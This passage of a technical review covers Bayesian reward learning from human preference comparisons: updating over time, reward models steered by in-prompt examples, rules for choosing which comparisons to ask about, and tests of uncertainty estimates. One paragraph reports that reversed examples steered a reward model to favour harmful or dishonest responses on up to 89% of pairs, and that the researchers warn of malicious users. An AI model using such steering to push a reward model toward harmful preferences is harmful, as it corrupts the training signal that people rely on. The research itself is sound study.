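Keeping every old answer is right only if the person's preferences stay the same. Kessler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one unknown mean and is simple enough for exact inference. When the model receives data centred on −1 and then data centred on 1, the exact posterior moves towards the average of all the data, which fits neither period. The update is correct, but the model wrongly assumes that one mean produced all the data. Similarly, a robot that keeps every old answer after its owner has come to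 prefer faster driving would end up at a speed between the old preference and the new one.

A Kalman filter can adapt to change through its drift term, which widens the belief before each update and so gives recent answers more weight. Chang and colleagues tested a filter on images that slowly rotated and on images whose pixels they reshuffled every 300 examples. It adapted faster than the alternatives. In PreferenceEKF, the drift adds only 0.006 to each variance over 60 answers, compared with a starting variance of 0.07, so it mainly keeps the weights from settling too early.

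*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) makes forgetting explicit by targeting the posterior given only the last N datasets. When a new dataset arrives, the evidence from the oldest one drops out entirely. In reward learning, a designer would have to guess how long an answer stays relevant and set N accordingly, because comparisons alone do not show whether an unexpected answer is a change of mind or a mistake.

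### Updating through the prompt

A language model can adapt to new answers without any change to its weights. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put example comparisons in the reward model's prompt, before the response it has to score. To update on a new answer, the user adds it to these examples.

Their model outputs two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence s. For responses A and B, it combines them into

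m = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) keeps each term positive. These define a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the range from 0 to 1, over the probability that the person prefers A. Its mean is m, the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a larger τ makes it narrower. With m = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 for τ = 5 and 0.06 for τ = 50.

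Hong and colleagues train the model once, on many sets of 1 to 16 example comparisons, each followed by a test comparison. The loss is lower when the model gives a high probability to the choice made in the test comparison, and it includes a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so the model can be more confident when it has more examples. They call this amortised variational inference because the network learns to output an approximate posterior instead of fitting one separately for each new set of answers.

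The confidence, τ, has a weaker basis than the Bayesian terms imply. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single observed choice, the loss is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ. The same algebra gives this value whatever share of people would pick A. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at τ = 82 after eight examples, even if half of them contradict the other half or none of them is relevant to the question. A trained network may depart from this value, but the loss pushes τ towards the number of examples, scaled by a factor the designer chooses, regardless of how much those examples reveal about the person.

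The mean does change with the examples. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response in chat, safety, code and mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% with no examples and fell to 67.8% when given the same 64, so the new model's ability to use examples comes from its training. With 64 examples, the new model scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model did with none, which is less than the variation between the new model's own runs.

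The method is more useful when the required preference differs from the one in the training data. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that harmful or dishonest responses counted as better, the model followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs. An ordinary reward model cannot do this without retraining. The researchers warn that a malicious user could steer the model in the same way and recommend restricting which examples users may supply.

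They also reversed only a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new moral dilemmas. The average mismatch fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64, lower than for a language model that they only asked to judge. They call this mismatch a calibration error, but it measures how closely the model's choices follow the mixture of examples and does not test whether the Beta distribution has the right width.

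Most of the improvement came from the penalty. In a similar test on safety comparisons with 32 examples, the mismatch was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples in the prompt, 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty, and 0.10 with a penalty that shrinks as examples accumulate.

Hong and colleagues also used the model to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with softplus(s) × u as the reward. The trained model solved 53.8% of the test problems, against 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. The gain depends on λ, since the result was 50.2% with λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1. A flaw of the product is that adding the same constant to every utility can change which response gets the higher reward, even though it changes no predicted comparison. For example, if two responses have utilities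 2 and 1.5 and softplus confidences 1 and 1.2, their rewards are 2 and 1.8, so the first is higher. Adding 10 to both utilities makes the rewards 12 and 13.8, so the second is higher.

Conditioning on examples moves computation from training to prediction, because the model has to process the stored answers in its input when it scores a response, although software can reuse some of that work. The prompt in these experiments held at most 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a few dozen comparisons of ordinary length but not for thousands.

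## Choosing the next comparison

A learner that keeps a belief over reward functions can identify comparisons whose answers it already expects and ask about others. It scores every available comparison with an *acquisition rule*, asks about the pair with the highest score, updates its belief and scores the pairs again. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so these rules optimize only the next question.

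### Four rules

Each rule can use M reward functions sampled from the belief, such as the members of an ensemble. For a pair A and B, let pᵢ be the probability of picking A under the i-th sampled function, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. If the probability of picking A is p, the entropy of the answer is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

- *Volume removal* scores a pair 2p̄(1 − p̄).
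- *Disagreement* scores it v(1 − v), where v is the share of sampled functions that give A the higher reward.
- *Predictive entropy* scores it H(p̄).
- *Information gain* scores it H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ), the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions.

Information gain is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the answer. The table applies the rules to three pairs, using five sampled functions for each pair. A function that gives exactly 0.5 counts as a vote for B.

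| Five probabilities of picking A | Volume removal | Disagreement | Predictive entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.5, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 bit | 0.0002 bits |

For the middle pair, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The four confident functions have an entropy of 0.29 bits each and the undecided one has 1 bit, for an average of 0.43 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.57 bits. Only information gain separates this pair clearly from both of the others. With two options, volume removal and predictive entropy always rank pairs in the same order, because both depend only on how close p̄ is to 0.5.

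The infomax rule from the Gemini Nano study scores each pair by the variance of the pᵢ, which is 0, 0.16 and 0.0001 for these pairs. Variance and information gain usually rank pairs the same way, but they can differ when all but one of the functions are nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.024 and an information gain of 0.17 bits, while 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 have a higher variance, 0.032, but a lower information gain, 0.095 bits.

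### Computing the gain from samples

Information gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief over reward functions. Computing it that way would mean updating the belief for each possible answer to each candidate pair, and then measuring the entropy of a distribution over thousands of weights. But the information that an answer carries about the reward equals the information that the reward carries about the answer, and the answer has only two possible values. Bıyık and colleagues use this symmetry to get a formula that needs only draws from the belief:

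gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_answers Σᵢ P(answer | i) · log₂( M · P(answer | i) / Σⱼ P(answer | j) ).

The learner runs both items through each sampled function once and does a little arithmetic. Getting the samples is harder, which is why, according to Zhou and Biyik, the 2020 work kept to low-dimensional reward models. Ensembles, Gaussian last layers and Kalman filters all provide samples for neural networks.

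A Gaussian belief allows a formula without samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods from experimental design that pick comparisons to maximise some measure of the accumulated information matrix. One such measure is the determinant. If C is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation, adding a comparison with feature difference ψ raises the information by about

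½ log₂( 1 + p(1 − p) · ψᵀC⁻¹ψ ).

In the car example, after the owner's first answer, another question that trades a unit of speed for a unit of comfort would yield about 0.19 bits of information. A question in which one drive is better by a unit on both features would yield 0.29 bits, because the first answer gave no information about that direction.

### Questions that people cannot answer

Volume removal, a rule Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures how much of the belief an answer eliminates before rescaling. Multiplying the belief by the likelihood of the answer "A" shrinks its total from 1 to p̄, so the answer removes 1 − p̄. The expected amount removed, over the two possible answers, is 2p̄(1 − p̄).

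If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, either answer halves every candidate's weight, which counts as removing half the volume. Rescaling then restores the original belief, so the robot learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this question gets the highest possible volume-removal score. Two different trajectories that the person likes equally also get the maximum score. The failure depends on the logistic likelihood, which Bıyık and Sadigh replaced with min(1, exp(w · ψ)) for faster sampling. Under that replacement, two identical trajectories leave every weight unchanged and remove no volume, which may help explain why volume removal had worked in earlier systems.

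Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the answer noise, so no separate penalty for hard questions is necessary.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks with linear rewards, running each experiment 100 times and choosing from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes answering its questions. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal a lot, because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the top score, but information gain still did better.

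Real people then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order. Fifteen people did the two simulated tasks and twelve worked with a physical robot arm. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart and preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain.

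Measuring each question's gain in bits also gives the learner a stopping rule. It subtracts a penalty from each gain, such as one for the time the question takes to answer, and stops when no remaining question has a positive score. With a penalty of 0.05 bits, the second pair in the table would be worth asking about, but the third would not.

### Neural network rewards on simulated robots

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which programs answer the comparisons in place of people and make human-like errors. Some flip 10% of their answers, some weigh the end of a clip more heavily than its start, and some rate similar clips as equal. The paper compared several ways of choosing clips on a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs per method and an ensemble of three reward networks. Choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random. Choosing for coverage, which spreads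 the questions over dissimilar clips, did no better than choosing at random and took longer.

Both the entropy of a single network and the variance across the ensemble worked as measures of uncertainty. Predictive entropy cannot be used to distinguish a torn person from missing evidence, as the table above shows, but this probably mattered less here because five of the six kinds of simulated people have no Bradley–Terry noise. Their answers don't become erratic when two clips are close in reward. The kind that calls similar clips equal did so more often for the uncertain pairs, yet the agents still learned better from those pairs. An answer of "equal" is informative because it places the reward gap near zero, whereas a noisy person's forced choice between the same clips would be close to a coin toss. B-Pref therefore supports choosing by uncertainty in general more than it supports any particular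 rule.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) is a longer version of the experiment in which Shin, Brown and Dragan crossed ensembles and dropout with disagreement and information gain. It adds eleven tasks to the original five.

| Method of choosing pairs | Beat random choice, original 5 tasks | Beat random choice, 11 added tasks |
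|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 4 | 10 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 3 | 7 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 1 | 3 (and 1 tie) |
| Dropout, information gain | 0 | 6 |

The added tasks are weak evidence, because an agent trained on stored data can do well on them without a useful reward. On one hopping-robot dataset, the agent scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 when every reward was the same constant. Shin and colleagues selected the original five tasks because agents trained with a constant reward did clearly worse on them.

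Even on those five, the ranking of the rules is not robust. Information gain beat disagreement on the kitchen robot, but lost by 103 to 139 under an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. When Shin and colleagues trained the agents with a different algorithm, dropout did better than the ensemble. These data are not enough to tell whether simple disagreement is better or worse than information gain.

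### Many questions at once

A company that collects answers from a crowd sends out questions in batches and retrains its reward model only between batches. An acquisition rule that scores each pair separately can then fill a batch with near-copies of one good question. In the table, asking about the middle pair once yields 0.57 bits. Asking twice yields 0.81 bits in total, rather than 1.14, and asking a third time would add still less.

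Bıyık and colleagues (2024) use a determinantal point process to choose batches of questions for learning linear rewards. This process draws random sets in which similar items rarely appear together. They weight it so that informative questions are also more likely to be chosen.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few language-model tests with real human answers. The learner chose which answers to reveal from a pool of 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, covering about 14,000 distinct posts. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and they retrained the ensemble from scratch after every batch.

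Information gain alone did no better than random choice on the Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving had reported the same disappointment in 2022, with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models. Melo and colleagues traced the problem to repetition: only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Their remedy adds a term for variety,

score = information gain + c · [ log D − digamma(n + 1) / d ].

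D measures how far a prompt's embedding lies from its neighbours in the pool, n is the number of nearby prompts the learner has already chosen, d is the length of the embedding, and c is a weight the designer sets. The digamma function grows roughly like a logarithm. The term is large for prompts in sparsely covered regions. Within a batch, the learner keeps the information gains fixed and updates only n after each pick, which takes little computation.

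With this score, the model needed 33% fewer answers than random choice to reach the same fit on held-out Reddit comparisons, averaged over five runs. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit was also 31% to 33% with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, so choosing the questions still helped with larger language models. Removing either the information gain or the variety term made the results worse. The study measured only how well the reward model predicted answers, and did not use it to train a language model.

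### When random choice is enough

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing questions. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and wrote their own candidate responses, which other AI models judged. Active selection did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long.

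Its one clear benefit was stability. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness comparisons using one of the judges, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs. The standard deviation across runs was 15.9 because a few runs collapsed. With chosen pairs, the score barely changed.

The rule in this test picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least probable on average, then the response pairs with the largest reward gap implied by the model. It does not maintain a probability distribution over rewards, so the result is stronger evidence against this heuristic than against choosing comparisons by information gain.

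Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also chose pairs with large gaps and got a large benefit. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses, an ensemble of small networks on a frozen model estimated each reward with its uncertainty, and a large language model judged one pair. They tried two new rules:

- *Double reverse Thompson sampling* draws one reward function and takes its favourite response, then draws another and takes its least favourite.
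- *DeltaUCB* takes the pair with the highest σ( upper bound of one reward − lower bound of the other ), the probability of a win under the most optimistic reading of the ensemble.

Datasets built with these rules trained better language models and better reward models than datasets from infomax, ordinary double Thompson sampling or fixed recipes. They matched some of the fixed recipes with as little as one sixth of the annotations.

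Selecting by information gain would reject many of these pairs, since the learner learns almost nothing about the reward from a pair whose winner every sampled function predicts with 99% confidence. But DPO trains on the pair directly, so a good response beside a bad one is useful even if the judge's verdict was predictable. That does not explain the better reward models as easily. Infomax may have done poorly because Melikidze and colleagues compute an interval for each response's reward separately, and arbitrary offsets between ensemble members can widen those intervals.

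The variety of the candidates probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Thirty models produce responses that vary widely in quality, so a selection rule can make a difference, while one model's responses to one prompt are often much alike. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the tenfold saving in the Gemma experiment was also with one model's responses, though part of that saving came from training online.

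### A poor belief gives poor questions

Every rule here assumes that the current belief is accurate. If a driving reward's frozen features leave out the gap to the car in front, the model gives no probability to rewards that depend on the gap, so the learner will not ask about it while any other question scores higher. Similarly, in the spoon-feeding task, an ensemble whose members had all learned the signed distance would give a low score to any question about a spoon behind the head. Random choice would occasionally pick such a question if the pool contained one. Including a few random questions in each batch can therefore help expose errors that the sampled functions share.

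The belief is also least accurate when the learner has few answers, which is when good questions would save the most comparisons. On a simulated running robot, Shin and colleagues varied the number of random comparisons made before active choice. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement helped most after 50 random comparisons. It helped less after 25, probably because the ensemble had too little data for its disagreement to be informative, and less after 100 because the reward model was already good. A better approximation does not necessarily extend the range of data sizes in which active choice helps. Zhou and Biyik's filter fitted held-out answers better than their ensemble did, but gained almost nothing from choosing its questions.

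Christiano and colleagues' 2017 rule relied on the votes of three networks, so it may have had the same problem. The rule hurt performance on some tasks.

### The whole reward or the best behaviour

Information gain gives equal weight to resolving every uncertainty about the reward, but an agent only needs to know the reward well enough to find the best behaviour.

Suppose a car can take the motorway, the coast road, a farm track or a flooded lane, and four sampled reward functions remain. Two rank the motorway first, and the other two rank the coast road first. All four rank the track and the lane below both, but they differ on which is worse.

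| Question | Probabilities under the four functions | Gain about the whole reward | Gain about the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track or lane? | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
| Motorway or coast road? | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |

The last column groups the functions by the route they rate highest and subtracts the average entropy of the groups' predictions, instead of the average entropy of the individual functions' predictions. Within each group, the probabilities for the track and the lane average 0.5, so comparing the two would not help the car choose a route, though plain information gain would still select that comparison.

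*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this idea to medicine. Clinicians compare patients' outcomes, and the goal is to learn which treatment produces outcomes they prefer. The learner picks the comparison with the largest expected information gain about that treatment effect, not about the clinicians' entire preference rule.

*Dueling bandits* are a family of methods that also aim to find the best option, by repeatedly picking two options and seeing which one wins. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends them to neural network rewards with a method called Neural-ADB. Each round has three steps.

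1. Pick the context, such as a prompt, that contains the pair of options with the most uncertain reward gap.
2. Take the option that the current network scores highest.
3. Pair it with the option that has the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about its gap to the first. An alternative version draws a random score for each option from a normal distribution with that uncertainty.

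The uncertainty is computed from the network's gradients, much as in a Laplace approximation. Verma and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost in the worst context. The bound shrinks roughly as √(d/T), where T is the number of answers and d is the problem's effective dimension. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose features hardly change during training.

The experiments used three artificial reward functions with ten options per context, and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Over ten runs, the version with the uncertainty bonus lost less reward on average than random choice and the other baselines on all three functions. It also lost the least reward in the worst context on two of the three. The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiments show that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but not how much it would help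 with people.

A bonus for uncertainty can still lead a learner to choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses learners that train a language model to favour responses whose reward might be high relative to a fixed reference, then compare two of its responses. In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the reference is the best response, the learner is unsure how the other two compare with it, so it keeps producing those two and comparing them with each other. These comparisons give no information about the gap to the best response. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the learner stays well short of the optimum for a time that grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting from the original model gets weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1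 and a penalty weight of 0.1, this lasts about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing a new response with the reference also fails if the reference is poor, because the new response wins nearly every time and such a predictable result provides almost no information. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current version of the language model with one from the previous version, so that the second response improves as the model does. They prove that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds in a simplified setting with no prompts and a finite list of responses. They do not test the method on a language model.

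## Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted

Every rule for choosing questions depends on the current belief about the reward, but researchers can't check that belief against an exact posterior except in tiny problems. Instead, they hold back some answers and measure how well the belief predicts them, or they build artificial problems where they know the true reward.

### Grading one answer at a time

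A common score is the *held-out log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answers people chose. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% scores −0.61, one that predicts 50% scores −0.69, and one that predicts 99% scores −1.39. The score is highest at the true probability, so overconfidence lowers it.

To compute the *expected calibration error*, the tester sorts the predictions by stated probability into bins, often ten, and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model is 90% sure on 50 comparisons and gets 40 right, and 60% sure on another 50 and gets 30 right, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Datasets usually list the preferred item in a fixed position, which would make every observed frequency 100%, so *RewardUQ* includes each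 pair in both orders. Zhou and Biyik found that their filter and last-layer sampling did best on this measure.

A low calibration error is easy to get. A model that gives every comparison fifty-fifty odds has zero error when each pair appears in both orders. *WildReward* (2026), which learns a reward model from ordinary human interactions, got a calibration error of 2.76% on RM-Bench without using a probability distribution over reward functions. It converted the gap between two scores into a probability, σ(a × gap + b), fitting a and b on half of the benchmark and measuring the error on the other half.

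Confidence bounds need a test of *coverage*: a 90% interval should contain the truth about 90% of the time. With real people, the tester sees answers and never the true probabilities, so only averages can be checked. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval, its mean reward plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The lowest plausible probability that A wins is then

σ( lowest reward of A − highest reward of B ).

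It sorts these lower bounds into bins and penalises a bin only if people picked A less often than the bin's average bound. For example, if the bounds in a bin average 0.70, the bin's error is 0.05 when people picked A 65% of the time and zero when they picked A 80% of the time.

This test catches intervals that are too narrow on average, but an interval from 0 to 1 always passes. An interval can also pass when it is wrong for many individual pairs. If the true probability is 0.95 for half of the pairs in the bin and 0.45 for the other half, the average is 0.70 and the error is zero, although the bound is wrong for half of the pairs.

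The most direct test checks whether the model is more uncertain on comparisons where its error is larger. This requires knowing the true probabilities, so testers run it with simulated people.

### Two coins

None of the scores for single answers can separate epistemic uncertainty from answer noise. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. Both have a 0.5 probability of heads on one toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

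The difference matters when making decisions. Suppose a player earns a dollar for each head and has 100 tosses. Tossing the fair coin every time earns $50 on average. Tossing the other coin once, then keeping it if it lands heads or switching to the fair coin if it lands tails, earns $74.75 on average. A player who knows only the single-toss probabilities has no reason to try the second plan.

For a reward model, the fair coin corresponds to a person who is torn, and the other coin to a person whose preference the learner has not yet discovered. The *joint log loss* distinguishes these two cases. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole series of answers. The table shows this loss for two beliefs after ten answers to the same question.

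| Belief about the person | Loss if 9 of 10 answers are A | Loss if 5 of 10 answers are A |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A 50% of the time | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Picks A either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds | 3.9 | 12.0 |

After one answer, both beliefs have a loss of 0.69. After ten, the loss is lower for the belief that fits the person, so the score penalises both claiming epistemic uncertainty when the person is torn and missing epistemic uncertainty when it is present.

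### Joint predictions on artificial problems

Osband and colleagues built their testbed around this score. It draws a random neural network, uses it to label random points with one of two classes, trains each method on between 1 and 1,000 of those labels, and tests its predictions on new points. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, which are known because they come from the random network. The exact posterior would have the lowest possible loss on average over many random networks, so the testbed can evaluate approximations to the posterior without computing it.

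| Method | Calibration error | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational method | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates another's weights from random numbers) | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
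| Markov chain Monte Carlo with gradients | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All seven methods perform about equally well when predicting single labels. When predicting ten labels jointly, the plain ensemble and dropout are barely better than a single network, while the ensemble with fixed random priors is much better. But that ensemble has the worst calibration error in the table, so a designer who chose by calibration would have rejected it.

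Methods with a lower joint loss also tended to make better decisions. In a second test, a learner repeatedly chose one of 1,000 actions by sampling a function from its belief and taking the action with the highest value under that function. The reward lost over 50,000 choices correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the loss on single labels. This comparison left out the much slower Monte Carlo method. The test problems favour neural networks, since a network of the same kind generated the labels, but the ranking of methods by joint loss held up when the researchers changed that network's width and activation function.

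### Testing the same question more than once

Scoring joint predictions may not distinguish good uncertainty estimates from bad ones if the test points are unrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Ten random draws from a bag of 1,000 coins have only about a 4% chance of repeating a coin, so a model that treats every coin as fair scores almost as well as one with the right belief about the biases. In a test with as few as five input features, the uninformed model's loss was less than twice the ideal model's even with 10,000 random points.

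Their remedy, *dyadic sampling*, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test points from them. A model that wrongly assumes every coin in the bag has the same bias would get a perfect score if the test used one input, but with two it loses points whenever the coins' biases differ. They call the method a heuristic and acknowledge that someone could design a model that does well on it and badly on a fuller test.

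Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this to reward models for Gemini Nano. After 40,000 simulated answers, a single reward network and their ensemble of ten predicted individual answers about equally well, but the ensemble had a far lower joint loss. They call this a "sanity check", and it is a fair one, though they also used the joint loss to choose both models' learning rates.

The simulator can answer the same question ten times with fresh noise, but Dwaracherla and colleagues note that a human rater who sees a question again would probably give the same answer. With a crowd, a tester can put each question to several raters. If the only rater is the robot's owner, the tester could instead ask related questions, such as several pairs of drives that all trade speed for comfort at about the same rate.

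### The first test on language

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were among the first to test a reward ensemble on text. They wanted to save human effort, because 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each take about four years of full-time work. Each ensemble member started from the same small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with its own randomly initialized final layer. They fine-tuned each member's whole network on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using a bootstrap that gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 for each member.

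The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. But using the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label did not significantly beat random choice over five runs. For each of 4,096 labels, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for one. It chose either the pair with the most disagreement among members, the pair with the least certain average prediction, or the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

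Gleave and Irving considered three explanations: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them, or a pool in which every comparison was about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated it as the truth, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. They then trained ensembles on answers sampled from this model and measured the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error.

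The correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, but the difference was not significant. By extrapolation, thousands of members might be enough. The average predictions were therefore trustworthy but the disagreement mostly was not, which shows the gap between single and joint predictions in a real reward model.

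They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and fine-tuning saves data by staying close to that model. They did not test this by pretraining several models. Consistent with their suspicion, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles with different pretraining runs hold up better under optimisation than ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning. It also reports its own negative result on selecting by disagreement.

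On the same Reddit comparisons, Melo and colleagues later beat random choice, needing a third fewer answers once they added a term for variety. Repetition probably explains less of the 2022 result, because picking one of 16 random comparisons at a time makes near-copies less likely. Choosing from only 16 also limits how much any selection rule can gain. Uncertainty helped a great deal in the Gemma experiment by Asghari and colleagues, where the learner could choose among freshly written responses, although the answers came from a simulator and the ensemble had fixed random priors.

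### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models. It compares four methods, whereas most earlier studies picked one and applied it directly.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
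| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer of a model fine-tuned with DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on one linear layer over a frozen language model | 32 billion |

In the dropout method, the reward for a response depends on how much more probable the fine-tuned model makes that response than the original model did, so there is no separate reward model. Both ensembles include the penalty that centres rewards on zero. The linear head uses the Hessian without its factors.

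The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on preferences. They trained every method on three sets of comparisons, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They tuned the settings on the smallest set only, discarding any with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 and choosing among the rest by a ranking score.

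That score calls a prediction *confident* if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If T predictions are right and F wrong, and the model is confident on C_T of the right ones and C_F of the wrong ones, then

score = C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 comparisons right.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
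| Unsure mostly when wrong | 60 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Often unsure | 40 | 5 | 0.34 |

Each confident error lowers the score by 1/36 and each confident success raises it by 1/84, so one confident error cancels more than two successes. Even so, a model can score well through accuracy alone. The always-confident model has no useful uncertainty estimate, yet it scores higher than the often-unsure model, whose confident predictions are right 89% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the always-confident model would score 0.62. The calibration limits during tuning guard against the worst cases, but a high score alone is not evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

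The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on the 62,000-pair set. The linear head's lead may depend partly on the width of the intervals. The researchers used half a standard deviation on each side for the linear head and two for the head ensemble and dropout, and narrower intervals produce more confident predictions.

The choice of starting model mattered most, especially for heads on a frozen network. The Skywork models were more accurate and also had more confident successes, so their advantage reflects both better rewards and better uncertainty estimates. Increasing model size gave diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence because confident errors fell more slowly than confident successes rose.

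Calibration differed little between the methods. The error on predictions typically stayed below 0.10 and the error on bounds below 0.04, though the bound error jumped sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model. This resembles the testbed's results on single labels. *RewardUQ* has no joint score, which might have distinguished the methods.

*RewardUQ* also did not train any language model against these rewards. The researchers left this out on purpose, because the training algorithm would add its own effects and make the quality of the uncertainty harder to see. As a result, the study does not show whether a ranking score of 0.5 rather than 0.4 makes a difference in practice.

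### Unfamiliar inputs

Uncertainty estimates matter most on behaviour unlike the training data, and the evidence there is thinner.

Some tests of *distribution shift* are mild. Gleave and Irving trained on Reddit posts and also tested on summaries of news articles, but their largest reward model was about as accurate on the news (65.9%) as on Reddit (64.8%). RewardBench also differs from *RewardUQ*'s training data, and calibration errors on it could exceed the limits set during tuning.

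Recalibration does not reliably carry over to new kinds of data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. They aren't trained on comparisons, but they have a similar calibration problem. The models consistently overestimated success, especially for solutions by weaker language models. The paper's own correction largely removed this bias, but standard recalibration methods did poorly on recent competition mathematics, which differed from the data used to fit them. The two fitted numbers in *WildReward* could fail in the same way, since they came from the benchmark that also supplied the test.

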